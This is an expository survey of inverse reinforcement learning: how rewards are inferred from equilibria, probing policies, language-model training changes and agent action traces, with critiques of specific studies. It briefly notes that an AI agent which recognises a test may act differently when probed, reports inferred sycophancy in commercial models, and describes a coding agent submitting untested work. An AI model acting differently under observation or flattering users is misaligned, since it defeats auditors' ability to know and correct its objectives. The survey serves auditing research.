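In a game, a new opponent counts as a new environment. One new opponent was enough to separate the cost weights in the earlier example with cross-costs. In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao and colleagues work out when a single equilibrium is enough to determine the reward.

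They study zero-sum games between softmax players in which the payoff is a weighted sum of d known features. Suppose a player with λ = 1 takes three actions 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Then the second action is worth ln(50/30) ≈ 0.51 less than the first on average, and the third is worth ln(50/20) ≈ 0.92 less. Each difference gives a linear equation in the weights, whose coefficients are the differences between the two actions' features, averaged over the opponent's policy.

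A player with three actions gives two equations, which can't determine four weights. In a zero-sum game, the opponent's choices depend on the same weights, so an opponent with three actions gives two more equations. In general, the number of equations is the players' total number of actions minus two. The d weights are unique if and only if d of these equations are independent.

There may be more equations than unknown weights but still too few independent equations to determine the weights. In one simulation, one player had four actions and the other had six, which gave eight equations for two weights. The estimates approached the true weights as the number of samples rose from 1,000 to a million. In another, both players had six actions, which gave ten equations for six weights, but too few were independent. The estimated payoffs did not converge to the true ones, although the equilibrium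 they predicted still approached the true equilibrium.

For cases like this, Liao and colleagues report the set of all weight combinations that satisfy the equations to within a tolerance and whose overall size is below a chosen limit. The tolerance shrinks as the number of samples, N, grows, so the set approaches the feasible set instead of collapsing to an arbitrary point. The distance between the two sets shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Without the size limit, the feasible set would be infinitely large, so the observer's choice of limit again affects the answer.

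In a simulated game with four states and six time steps, increasing the sample from 10,000 to 100,000 reduced the error in the predicted policies by 66% but the error in the rewards by only 41%.

### Choosing the opponent's policy

When one equilibrium isn't enough to identify the reward, the observer may be able to replace one of the players. In the games that Bergerault and colleagues study, the observer can be the leader, who commits to a new policy in each round, and the follower makes a softmax response. The leader tries to learn the follower's reward well enough to choose its own best policy.

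A small example, based on their proof that watching a single pair of policies can fail, shows why. The leader chooses left or right, the follower chooses up or down, and the leader earns 1 whenever the follower goes up. There are two possible followers. Follower 1 gains 0.5 by going up instead of down if the leader goes left, and loses 0.5 if the leader goes right. For follower 2, these payoffs are reversed. If the leader goes each way half the time, both followers are indifferent and go up half the time, so no number of observations of this behaviour can distinguish them.

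The difference matters to the leader. With λ = 0.25, a leader who always goes left gets follower 1 to go up 88% of the time, but follower 2 only 12%. Always going right has the opposite effect. No single policy comes closer than 0.38 to the best possible result against both followers.

Almost any other policy would eventually reveal which follower the leader faces, but some would do so much faster. If the leader always goes left, three observations are enough to identify the follower correctly 96% of the time. If the leader goes left 60% of the time, follower 1 goes up about 60% of the time and follower 2 about 40%, so the leader would need about 75 observations to be equally reliable.

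Bergerault and colleagues' algorithm automates this choice. They assume that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that the leader knows λ. After a warm-up period that tries a planned mix of policies, the algorithm repeats the same steps in every round:

1. It finds the weights that make the follower's past actions most likely.
2. For each policy the leader could adopt, it calculates how much the follower's response would reveal about the weights that are still uncertain. A response reveals little if the follower is almost certain to choose one option, or if the options hardly differ in the relevant features.
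3. The leader adopts the most informative policy, and the algorithm adds the follower's response to the data.

The leader's loss is how much less it earns by planning its final policy with the estimated weights instead of the true ones. Bergerault and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this loss is at most proportional to d/√K, apart from logarithmic factors, where K is the number of rounds after the warm-up.

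They also prove that, in the hardest games, no algorithm can make the average loss fall faster than √(d/K). So no method can improve on the dependence on K, although the two formulas depend differently on d. K excludes the warm-up, so it can understate the total data used. In the theory, the warm-up grows exponentially as the follower becomes less random or its reward weights get larger.

### Rangers and poachers

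Bergerault and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulation of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, based on records of elephant movements. The simulation represents the park as a grid with 23 accessible locations. The rangers decide how often to use each of 23 patrol schedules, and a poacher responds by choosing a location. The poacher's true reward is the location's value, reduced by up to two-thirds depending on patrol coverage. The algorithm receives three features (coverage, value, and their product) and has to infer the weight of each.

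Over 50 runs, the algorithm did about as well as the alternatives or better. Some alternatives used one random patrol policy throughout, or a new random one each round. Others learned from expert patrols that were already optimal or in equilibrium, which real rangers would not have. The best of the expert-based methods came close to the algorithm on the task its expert was optimal for.

The algorithm had a clearer advantage when the rangers used the inferred reward for ten other objectives, such as prioritizing particular areas. The expert's data came from the poacher's response to a single patrol policy, but the new objectives required patrols the poacher had not yet faced.

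A separate test shows when choosing policies carefully is worth the effort compared with choosing them at random. In this game, only one of the leader's actions affected the follower's reward. The algorithm quickly concentrated on that action and learned the weight, while the random methods spent many rounds on the others. The algorithm's advantage grew with the number of uninformative actions.

The simulated poacher matched the algorithm's assumptions exactly, including the features and the choice model. The method also covers only games where each player makes one choice per round. Bergerault and colleagues describe games with changing states as an open problem, so the method can't yet choose how a joystick opponent should move.

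### Learning while trying to win

Interacting with an agent isn't enough to settle its reward. In cooperative IRL, a person and a machine act in the same environment, and the person can actively help the machine learn what the person wants. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) points out that the reward remains ambiguous if they share only one task.

*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that has its own reward, which may partly conflict with the other agent's. The learner plays against the agent and looks for the reward that makes the agent's moves most likely. It then changes its policy to earn more of its own reward, and repeats the process.

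The learner sees the agent respond to several policies, but doesn't choose those policies for what they would reveal. A game with one informative action shows how this could go wrong. That action gives the leader a reward of 1 if the follower then picks the second of its two options, and every other action gives 0.75. If the leader always used the informative action, the follower would pick the second option 88% of the time, so the leader should use it. But a leader that starts by assuming the follower is indifferent expects a reward of only 0.5 from that action. If it only seeks reward, it will always choose one of the other actions and never discover its mistake.

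Mao and colleagues' method also fits the reward only to the latest trajectories in each round. It starts from the previous estimate but doesn't combine the equations from different policies. Combining them would narrow the feasible reward set.

In the reported tests, across four simulated environments, the learner and the other agent earned within 5% of what they would earn if the true rewards were known. These tests measured how well the agents played, not whether the inferred reward was correct. The method also has a guarantee, containing 1/√K, that the optimisation settles, but K here is the number of optimisation steps. The optimisation could settle at any reward function in the feasible set.

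### Trying this on a real agent

All of these methods assume that the agent's reward stays the same while the observer changes something else. If there are more equations than unknowns, the observer can test this assumption by checking whether a single reward function satisfies them all. The observer can also restore the original conditions at the end. If the agent no longer behaves as it did at the start, either its reward or its way of choosing has changed, and combining the recordings would be a mistake.

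The choice model also has to hold in the new conditions. Bergerault and colleagues assume that the follower knows the leader's new policy and responds immediately, but a real poacher might need weeks to notice that the patrols had moved. Until then, the observer would misread the poacher's choices, as with the dot-player that hadn't yet adjusted to the bar.

A trained network with fixed parameters poses a similar problem. It can adapt to a new opponent only through what it observes during play, and its behaviour may be a habit from training instead of a best response. Waiting for the behaviour to settle would rule out a delay in adapting, but the settled behaviour could still be a habit.

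Probing can also be harmful or dangerous. The algorithm for the rangers chooses patrols only for the information they provide, and its guarantee covers only the final policy, so it does not penalise a patrol that would leave the elephants unprotected for a month. Khakpour and colleagues' recordings contained too few close encounters to determine how much weight most drivers put on avoiding conflicts, but nobody should stage near misses to measure it. An observer limited to safe and permitted situations has to accept the ambiguity that remains.

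The agent must also respond to a probe as it would to the same situation at any other time, and an AI agent that recognises a test may not. The simulated poacher responds to each patrol separately and ignores what the rangers might learn from its choice. A real poacher who knew about the experiment could avoid the most valuable areas for a while so that the rangers would later guard the wrong places. More rounds would then only make the algorithm more confident in the wrong weights.

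## What has been inferred about the training rewards of language models?

Language models are easier to study than poachers because an observer can give a model the same prompt thousands of times, and its earlier answers don't affect the next one. With open models, the observer can also compare copies saved before and after training. Researchers have used these advantages to infer training rewards, mostly from short answers to single prompts.

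### Text as a series of decisions

Text generation can be treated as a decision problem in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. In *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024), each episode starts with a prompt, each action adds a token to the text, and the episode ends when the model produces an end marker.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives a score to a whole response. The language model then learns to earn high scores. The score usually arrives only once, with the last token. Developers also penalise the model for drifting away from a reference model, which is normally a copy saved before this stage. If λ is the weight on the penalty, the best policy gives response y to prompt x a probability proportional to

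π_ref(y|x) × exp(R(x,y)/λ),

where π_ref is the reference model's probability and R is the score. This is the softmax rule with a different starting point, because equally good responses keep the odds they had in the reference model. An observer can run it backwards:

R(x,y) = λ log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + a constant for each prompt.

Suppose two responses each had a 2% chance of being produced before training, and afterwards one has an 8% chance and the other still has 2%. The first response's reward must be 1.39λ higher than the second's.

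This calculation assumes that training reached the best policy. Training may stop earlier, and the formula counts any side effect of training as reward. Even when the assumption holds, the observer can't compare rewards across prompts or work out which tokens earned them. If a three-token response earned 3 in total, the model may have received 0, 0 and 3, or 5, −4 and 2. These differ only by potential shaping, which doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

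### A reward that fits every model

Without a reference model, the ambiguity is much worse. Suppose a model continues "The cake was" with "lovely" 60% of the time, "dry" 30% and "blue" 10%. Under the plain reward from the two-state example, the logarithm of each action's probability, these tokens have rewards of −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30. With λ = 1 and no discounting, the value of every state is log(0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0, so looking ahead changes nothing and the softmax rule reproduces the original probabilities.

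Rafailov and colleagues point out that a language model is always softmax-optimal for some reward. This is true even of an untrained model with random parameters. Finding a reward that fits a model's text perfectly is therefore no evidence that the model has an objective beyond producing that text. To learn more, researchers compare text from before and after training and restrict the reward to a fairly simple function of the text.

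### Models trained to be less toxic

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried to recover the reward used to train language models against toxic language. They began with a model that completed prompts with an adjective. The training reward was about 0.5 for an adjective on a non-toxic list and −0.5 for one on a toxic list. Training reduced the number of toxic adjectives in 500 completions from 151 to 0 and raised the number of non-toxic ones from 217 to 499. To infer the reward, they used non-toxic completions from the trained model as good examples and toxic completions from before training as bad examples. This selection made the reward much easier to infer, because toxicity was bound to be the main difference between the two groups.

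The main experiment used models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. The inferred reward was a weighted sum of a model's internal features. In each round, the algorithm scored 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences, then adjusted the weights so that non-toxic sentences would score higher than toxic ones by a set margin. It penalised pairs more heavily when the toxic sentence scored higher.

According to the published version, the inferred rewards predicted human preferences with up to 85% accuracy (the first version gave 80.40%). Accuracy here means how often a reward correctly classifies a sentence as toxic or non-toxic, according to labels in a public dataset. Half of the 500 test sentences were toxic. The larger model's reward correctly classified 95.2% of the toxic sentences and 74.0% of the others, an average of 84.6%, although the paper's main text gives 88.5%.

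An inferred reward can agree with the labels without matching the training reward. The larger model's inferred reward agreed with the true reward on only 72% of the test sentences. In 14.6% of cases, it classified a sentence correctly when the true reward did not. This would improve a toxicity filter, but it is an error when the aim is to find out what the model was trained on. The successful runs also appear to have used labelled sentences from the same dataset in place of the models' own outputs. If so, they show that the algorithm can learn about toxicity from clear examples, but they are much weaker evidence that it can infer a hidden reward from a model's behaviour.

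Joselowitz and colleagues then trained new models on the inferred rewards. The table gives the probability of a toxic continuation on a standard set of prompts, averaged over 15 training runs.

| Model | Before RLHF | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The smaller model's result is encouraging. The larger model's result is not very informative, because even training on the true reward hardly reduced that model's toxicity. When the original training had gone badly and barely changed the text, the inferred rewards were also poor, and one classified every test sentence as non-toxic.

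Joselowitz and colleagues studied non-identifiability by saving the smaller model's inferred reward after each of 60 rounds. Eight of these rewards classified sentences about equally well but gave them very different scores. Some mainly penalized toxic text, while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. The researchers consider this variety a strength because it might reflect the range of human preferences, and developers could choose the version that suits them. But the original model had only one training reward, so the variety reflects the data's failure to determine that reward rather than differences in what people want.

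Some of the variety is also harmless, because subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change any comparison between responses. The model's behaviour therefore can't show where zero should be. The smaller model's reward averaged about 11 for non-toxic sentences and 1 for toxic ones, so half the toxic sentences had positive scores. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, subtracting 5 from all of them would give about 79% of the toxic sentences negative scores and leave about 85% of the others positive.

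### A direct comparison with known rewards

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared inferred rewards with the original ones more directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each of five known reward models. They then trained a separate network to pick out the trained model's response when it was mixed with four responses from the earlier model. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the best score for this task is log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. The network can therefore estimate the formula above from samples of text, without access to either model's probabilities.

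The Spearman correlation between the inferred and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, and the two agreed on 84% to 88% of pairs. In one test, a new model trained on the inferred reward scored 4.41 on the true reward, compared with 4.55 for the original trained model and 2.15 for the model before training. But a method that learned from the same two sets of responses without a separate reward model scored 4.52, so the correlations are better evidence that the reward was recovered than the retraining result is. Beigi and colleagues claim to need only a reward that explains how training changed the model, not the exact training reward.

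### The Alignment Auditor

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, infer a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of features, which they compute by averaging a language model's internal activations over a text. Before seeing any data, they give each weight a bell-curve distribution centred on zero.

For each prompt, the researchers take a continuation of about 20 tokens from a model trained to be less toxic and another from the earlier model. They treat the trained model's continuation as the preferred one and use the softmax rule to calculate how probable that preference is under each set of weights. Sets that predict the preferences well become more probable. The exact distribution over weights is too hard to compute, so they approximate it with a separate bell curve for each weight.

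For a 1-billion-parameter model, the average inferred reward scored the trained model's continuation higher in about 75% of pairs. Toxicity alone may not explain this figure. On a set of high-risk prompts, the earlier models wrote toxic continuations at most 26% of the time. A reward that scored all of these lower and ranked the other pairs at random would be right 63% of the time. The inferred reward may reflect smaller differences in toxicity, which the true reward also measured, or unrelated changes in style.

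### Does a narrower distribution mean more evidence?

Bou and colleagues split the data into five rounds and started each round from the distribution produced by the previous one. They measured the distribution's width by adding up the logarithms of the weights' variances. The total was −196 with a single round and −897 with five, which they interpreted as a dramatic reduction in non-identifiability.

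The change is smaller for individual weights. If there is one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in the model's internal representation, a typical weight's standard deviation was only about 16% smaller with five rounds than with one. The reward put almost the same share of pairs in the right order (76.0% with one round and 75.2% with five), although it became somewhat better at separating toxic from non-toxic text. Splitting the data into rounds adds no evidence, because with exact calculations five rounds would give the same distribution as a single round on all the data. Any extra narrowing must therefore come from additional data or from the approximation.

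More data can also narrow the distribution around an incorrect reward. Suppose the training reward favours answers of medium length, and the earlier model's answers are too short as often as they are too long. A reward that is linear in length can't represent a preference for medium length. If the auditor starts with a standard deviation of 1 for the weight on length, then observes 100 pairs whose lengths differ by one unit, 50 in each direction, the weight ends up centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The auditor has become confident that length doesn't matter because the assumed form of the reward excluded the correct one.

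The approximation can also make the auditor overconfident. Suppose the auditor uses two measures of length, words and letters, that always rise and fall together. The data then determine only the sum of the two weights. In the correct distribution, each weight has a standard deviation of 0.71, because one could be higher if the other were lower. Approximating that distribution with a separate bell curve for each weight reduces both standard deviations to 0.20. The auditor then appears to know how the reward is divided between words and letters, which no amount of this data could reveal. A language model's internal features can overlap in a similar way, though usually less completely.

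The related method in *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) has the same difficulty in separating evidence from assumptions. It gives extra weight to pairs of responses that the inferred reward puts in the wrong order or scores almost equally, and requires the preferred response to win these pairs by a minimum margin. The paper proves that this requirement shrinks the set of feasible rewards. But multiplying a reward by a large enough number makes any positive difference meet the margin. Apart from exact ties, the requirement therefore removes only rewards that are too small in scale, and leaves every possible ranking of the responses. The paper also reports that the method recovers known rewards better than standard IRL in practice, which is stronger evidence for the method than the theorem.

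### Unfamiliar inputs and training tests

The distribution also gives an uncertainty for each text, which is high when plausible rewards give it very different scores. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tested whether this uncertainty could identify the affected outputs. The area under the curve was 0.86 to 0.88, while a toxicity classifier scored below 0.6, which is close to guessing. The uncertainty could therefore help an auditor notice unusual inputs.

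They also found a correlation of 0.989 between the uncertainty and a text's distance from the training data. Much of this follows from the formula. For a linear reward with separate bell curves, the variance of a text's score is

Σ σᵢ² φᵢ²,

where φᵢ is the value of feature i and σᵢ is the standard deviation of its weight. The researchers had rescaled the features so that the training average was zero, so the variance automatically grows as a text moves away from that average. Even a distribution that had learned nothing would show this pattern. The uncertainty can therefore warn that a text is unfamiliar, but a low value doesn't show that the inferred reward is right.

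In the final test, Bou and colleagues trained the earlier model again, using the average of the inferred distribution as the reward. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to write fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluent text, and its toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward. This is good evidence that the later rewards were more useful, but it doesn't show that the width of the distribution was correct, because the training used only the average.

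Bou and colleagues also applied the method to a reward for helpfulness, and the inferred reward ordered about 73% of pairs correctly. Increasing the model from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters hardly changed this. They acknowledge that a linear reward on fixed features may be too restrictive for complex behaviour.

### Starting from named motives

The weights in the Alignment Auditor belong to internal features with no obvious meaning. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, instead start with motives that psychologists have used to explain polite speech in people. In their questions, someone asks a speaker for an opinion on, say, a cake. The language model is told the speaker's rating of the cake, from one to five stars, and chooses what to say from eight phrases, such as "not amazing".

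The researchers assume that the choice depends on a weighted sum of three motives:

- conveying the true rating
- making the listener feel good
- appearing to have a particular balance between honesty and kindness.

They ask the language model separately which phrases are true of which ratings. They then assume softmax choice and infer the weights, the noise level and the balance the speaker wants to project, from 0 (pure kindness) to 1 (pure honesty).

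In commercial models from early 2025, a small amount of reasoning before answering moved the projected balance about 0.23 towards honesty. Telling the models to be informative or kind shifted their answers in the expected direction, and by more than it shifted people's. When told to make the listener feel good, the models put less weight on information and more on appearances. Murthy and colleagues suggest that this pattern is a sign of sycophancy.

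They also followed two open models through training on human or synthetic feedback. The inferred weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data or training algorithm. Feedback that emphasised truthfulness led to a higher weight on information than feedback that emphasised harmlessness did. This result makes sense, but it doesn't test whether the method recovers a training reward, because the weights describe choices among eight polite or impolite phrases and the reward models scored general responses.

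The researchers chose the motives in advance, which makes the results easy to interpret. But if a language model often picks "not amazing" because the phrase is common in online reviews, the method still has to attribute the habit to some combination of honesty, kindness, concern for appearances and noise. On held-out answers, the inferred parameters had half the average squared error of randomly chosen ones (0.03 compared with 0.06). This suggests that the parameters capture something about the answers, but it doesn't show that these three motives explain them better than other motives or habits would. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that other goals may describe language models better.

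### Nobody answers back

In all of these experiments, the model responds once and the episode ends. Even in the study of politeness, where the cognitive model includes the speaker's beliefs about how a listener will interpret a phrase, no listener replies.

In a conversation, the next state also depends on what the other person writes. Suppose a model can either guess what a user wants, which earns 0.6 on average, or ask a question, which earns 1 if the user replies and 0 otherwise. If 80% of users reply, asking earns 0.8 on average. An observer who treated each response as a complete episode would infer a reward 0.2 higher for asking than for guessing, and would expect the model to prefer questions with any group of users. But if only 40% of users reply, asking earns 0.4 on average, so guessing is better under the same training reward.

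This is the same problem as inferring a player's payoffs from play against a single opponent. Researchers could address it by training models on a known reward that depends on the whole conversation, inferring the reward from conversations with one group of users, and testing the inferred reward's predictions with another group. The studies of single responses do not include this test, which matters more for agents that act through tools, because programs and other agents can also change the situation between actions.

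## What has been inferred from the action traces of automated agents?

An AI agent that fixes software or trades shares leaves a log of its actions, called an action trace, which is the software equivalent of a joystick player's trajectory. Most research on such traces describes agents, tells them apart or predicts their next actions. Much less of it infers a reward function, and the clearest attempts concern trading algorithms, which act against one another in markets.

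### What a trace contains

*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) splits a trace into turns, each with an observation, a thought and an action. In a coding agent's trace, the observation might be an error message, the thought a sentence about the likely cause, and the action a command to open a file. A log may also contain the time of each step and the agent's messages to people or other programs.

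Most situations recorded in the monkeys' penalty-shot game closely resembled other recorded situations. A coding agent rarely faces the same situation twice, because its state includes everything it has read so far. Its actions range from a one-word reply to a long program, and a user may change the instructions halfway through. The log may also omit something that affected the agent's choices, such as hidden instructions from the company that runs it.

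Before running IRL on a trace, an analyst has to decide which situations count as the same state and which outputs count as the same action. The analyst also has to supply a choice model, a discount factor, some restriction on the reward, and an estimate of how the tools, users and other agents respond.

The way an analyst groups states can by itself change the inferred objective. Suppose an agent tests its work before submitting it 90% of the time when the testing software works, and 10% of the time when it is broken. With λ = 1, testing is worth 2.2 more than submitting at once when the software works, and 2.2 less when it is broken. An analyst who overlooked whether the software worked, and saw both cases equally often, would find that the agent tests half the time and infer that it is indifferent.

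Gao and colleagues aim to describe behaviour rather than infer rewards. They built a vocabulary of 10 kinds of action, such as planning, reasoning and executing, with 46 subtypes and 120 finer categories. A language model applies these labels to passages in a trace. In 100 traces each from SWE-Agent and HyperAgent, two programs that repair software, executing accounted for 29.5% of SWE-Agent's labels and 17.3% of HyperAgent's, while reasoning accounted for 15.7% and 24.0%. Both programs were given the task of resolving reported faults, so the difference probably reflects how each system organises its work more than its objective.

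The finer labels can point to possible bad habits. In one trace, SWE-Agent noted that it should test a change but couldn't run the necessary server, then submitted the change anyway. In a sample of 32 traces, it submitted after acknowledging such a limit in 4 of 16 failed attempts and 1 of 16 successful ones. These numbers are too small to link the habit to failure. The labels also don't show whether the agent cares little about testing or cares a lot but has no way to test, since it would submit in either case.

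### Telling trading algorithms apart

Trading algorithms leave much tidier traces. In *Gaussian process-based algorithmic trading strategy identification*, Yang, Qiao and colleagues (2015) examined how far an observer can characterise individual traders from their actions. They used a month of market messages for E-Mini S&P 500 futures, contracts whose value follows an index of large US companies. Each message records the account, time to the millisecond, price, quantity, and whether the trader is placing, changing or cancelling an order.

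The existing rules sorted accounts by trading volume and holdings, but only 36% of about 120 busy accounts stayed in the same category throughout the month. Yang and colleagues instead inferred a reward function from each trader's orders and used it to tell traders apart.

Yang and colleagues reduced the market to five variables. Four measure the imbalance between buy and sell orders at different distances from the current price, and the fifth is the trader's own holdings. Each can be low, neutral or high, which gives 3⁵ = 243 states. The trader's 22 possible actions include placing or cancelling an order at one of ten price levels. They used the behaviour of the whole market to estimate how the state changes, so all the other traders became part of the environment.

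For each state, the method treats the action that the trader took most often as better than the alternatives. It then looks for rewards that would explain these preferences, assuming that an action earns similar rewards in similar states. This assumption, expressed as a Gaussian process, lets the method estimate rewards in states where the trader rarely appeared. It also selects one set of rewards from the many that fit the preferences. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity, calling the IRL problem "highly under-specified".

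They tested the fingerprints on ten high-frequency trading accounts, with 80 sample recordings from each. For every pair of accounts, they trained a classifier on some of the inferred rewards and used it to identify which account had produced each of the remaining rewards. The classifiers were right 96.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With rewards from an older, linear IRL method, accuracy was 60.4%.

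The linear method had done better in *Behavior based learning in identifying High Frequency Trading strategies* (Yang, Paddrik and colleagues, 2012), where it distinguished high-frequency trading from other strategies in a simulated market with over 90% accuracy. The test on the ten real accounts was harder because they all followed high-frequency strategies, and because the recordings covered only some of the situations to which each algorithm could respond.

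The 96.5% measures how well the classifier matched recordings to accounts. The researchers couldn't check whether the rewards were correct, because they didn't know what the algorithms' owners had designed them to maximise. To identify accounts, the method only has to infer similar rewards from recordings of the same account and different rewards from recordings of different accounts. The plain reward from the two-state example, the logarithm of each action's probability, could do this without revealing anything about profit or risk. Much of the gap between the two methods may also arise because the linear method's reward depended only on the state, while the newer method's also depended on the action and could therefore preserve more of each trader's policy.

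A fairer test of the reward step would compare it with a classifier that uses only how often each account takes each action in each state. An inferred reward can't contain more information about an account than the recording it came from, although smoothing could make that information easier to use when data are scarce.

Yang and colleagues hoped that regulators could use the method to detect fraud, where it matters whether the method identifies a strategy's objective or only its characteristic pattern of trades. One trader might cancel a large order because the price has moved, while another might place a similar order only to mislead other traders, always intending to cancel it. To tell them apart, an observer would need to know what each trader gains from the others' reactions. A model that treats those reactions as part of the environment can include their average effect, but it can't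 predict how either trader would behave if the others stopped reacting.

### Trained traders with known rewards

Researchers can test inferred rewards against a known reward when the traders are simulated, as they can with trained agents in games. In *Towards Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Limit Order Book Dynamics*, Roa-Vicens, Chtourou and colleagues (2019) built a small market around an order book, which lists the offers to buy and sell that are waiting to be matched. At each step, three simple traders each add one order and are more likely to join whichever side had more unmatched orders after the previous step. An expert trader decides how many orders to match on each side before seeing the new ones.

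One version of the expert earned 1 for each order it matched. The other also had a reason to avoid building up holdings. Its reward was

1 − exp(−α(m − β|i|)),

where m is the number of orders matched, i is the trader's holdings, and α and β set its attitude to risk. If both are 1, for example, an expert that starts with no holdings earns 0.86 by matching one order on each side, which leaves its holdings at zero. If it matches two orders on the same side, it earns nothing.

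Roa-Vicens and colleagues gave three IRL methods between 512 and 16,384 demonstrations. They then calculated the best policy for each inferred reward and measured how much less true reward it earned than the expert's policy. All three methods did fairly well with the simple reward. With the more complicated one, the method that assumed a linear reward did clearly worse than the other two.

The researchers chose this score because different reward functions could have produced the same demonstrations. When they say a method can "discover" the expert's reward, they mean it finds a reward with a similar best policy in the same market. The three simple traders never changed their rules, so the test can't show whether the inferred rewards would work against different traders.

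In a second study, *Adversarial recovery of agent rewards from latent spaces of the limit order book* (2019), Roa-Vicens, Wang and colleagues used a more realistic market. They trained a neural network to imitate how the order book for shares in the Chinese company Tencent changed over 60 trading days. They used three learning algorithms to train traders in this artificial market, and recorded 100 trajectories of 1,000 steps from each. They then applied AIRL, the single-agent method that MA-AIRL extends, and GAIL, which imitates behaviour without recovering a usable reward. For the evaluation, they used market data from the following month.

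| Trader's learning algorithm | Trader's return | AIRL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage actor-critic | 5,047 | 2,433 (48%) | 1,563 (31%) |
| Double deep Q-network | 4,177 | 2,151 (51%) | 1,575 (38%) |
| Policy gradient | 1,483 | 1,268 (85%) | 1,029 (69%) |

AIRL earned more than GAIL every time, but it recovered only about half the return of the two best traders. Roa-Vicens and colleagues attribute its advantage to rewards that stay valid when the market changes. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly, because it scored the policies that AIRL had learned alongside its rewards instead of training new traders on those rewards. It also didn't compare the inferred rewards with the true ones.

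### Battles between game programs

Continuous play between automated agents is closer to the joystick game. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification*, Rucker, Adams and colleagues (2021) simulated 36 battles between a red force of 12 computer-controlled players and a blue force of 11. The red force always attacked directly. The blue force attacked directly in 12 battles, tried to go around the enemy in 13 and fell back in 11. The researchers recorded each player's position and health every three seconds.

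They described a blue player's situation by its distances from the nearest and farthest players on each side and by the angles of fire between the forces. From these features, they inferred a reward function for the blue force in each battle. Clustering and classification methods could identify the strategies from these rewards. As with the trading accounts, the researchers could check the results against the names of the strategies, but they did not know what reward, if any, would make the game's built-in programs behave this way.

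To infer the rewards, Rucker and colleagues had to calculate what would happen if a blue player moved differently. In their simplified model, every other player repeats its recorded movements no matter what that player does. Suppose a blue player runs to one side and the enemy turns to face it, exposing itself to the rest of the blue force. In the model, the enemy would turn at the same moment even if the player had stayed still, so the method can't infer that the player ran in order to make the enemy turn. Treating another driver's path as fixed is the same simplification, and it distorted the inferred weights in the two-player tests.

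None of these studies infers rewards from continuous play between deployed AI agents. The futures-market algorithms were deployed and reacted to one another, but the IRL analysis modelled each one as a single agent in a fixed environment.

### Language models with assigned profiles

In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2026) tested what an observer could learn from the traces of language-model agents. They used classifiers trained on labelled traces rather than IRL. All the agents used Llama 3.1-8B and explored a text-based dungeon of 100 rooms.

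Each agent's prompt assigned it one of four motives (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of the nine "alignments" from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, which combine good, neutral or evil with lawful, neutral or chaotic. This gives 36 profiles. The alignments describe moral values, not beliefs about facts, although Starace and Soule call them belief systems.

Some rooms contained objects that tested the agents' motives. A golden idol, for instance, is valuable but heavy, so an agent seeking wealth should take it and one seeking speed should leave it. Many more rooms contained moral dilemmas, in which the agent could help, disrupt or ignore what was happening. The agents completed 17,400 episodes, averaging about 90 steps each. After further filtering, 10,338 episodes remained for training and testing the classifiers.

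| What the classifier predicts | Accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Motive (4 options) | 98–100% | 25% |
| Alignment (9 options) | 34.0% | 11.1% |
| Full profile (36 options) | 34.0% | 2.8% |

The difference is even larger when measured as information. It takes 2 bits to identify one of four equally common motives, and the predictions provided 1.95. Identifying the alignment takes 3.17 bits, and the predictions provided 0.52.

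The classifiers received actions and text, including a question the agent asked before each move. An agent that asks what a sceptre is worth reveals its motive. But an earlier type of classifier identified 99.9% of motives with or without the questions, and the questions didn't improve its 23.0% accuracy on alignments.

Starace and Soule attribute the asymmetry to how directly each label affects behaviour. An agent seeking wealth collects valuable things, whereas an agent might help a stranger out of duty, compassion or a wish to keep the world in balance. Evil alignments were easier to identify (43.0% on average) than good ones (30.5%), perhaps because few other profiles involve betrayal or exploitation. The classifier often labelled agents with unclear behaviour True Neutral, the middle category, and only 23% of its True Neutral predictions were correct.

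Starace and Soule compare this result with non-identifiability in IRL. If several alignments lead to the same choices, no classifier can separate them. For example, if the nine alignments formed three groups of three that behaved identically, the best possible accuracy would be 33%, close to the observed 34.0%. But a classifier that always identified the right group would provide 1.58 bits, three times as much as this one did. So either this classifier also confuses alignments from different groups, or the real pattern of overlap is different. They say their experiments can't show how much of the missing information was absent from the traces and how much the classifiers failed to extract.

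Even the motives became harder to identify when other language models played the same 36 profiles.

| Model playing the profiles | Motive accuracy | Alignment accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B (used for training) | 100% | 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 16.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 64% | 11.4% |

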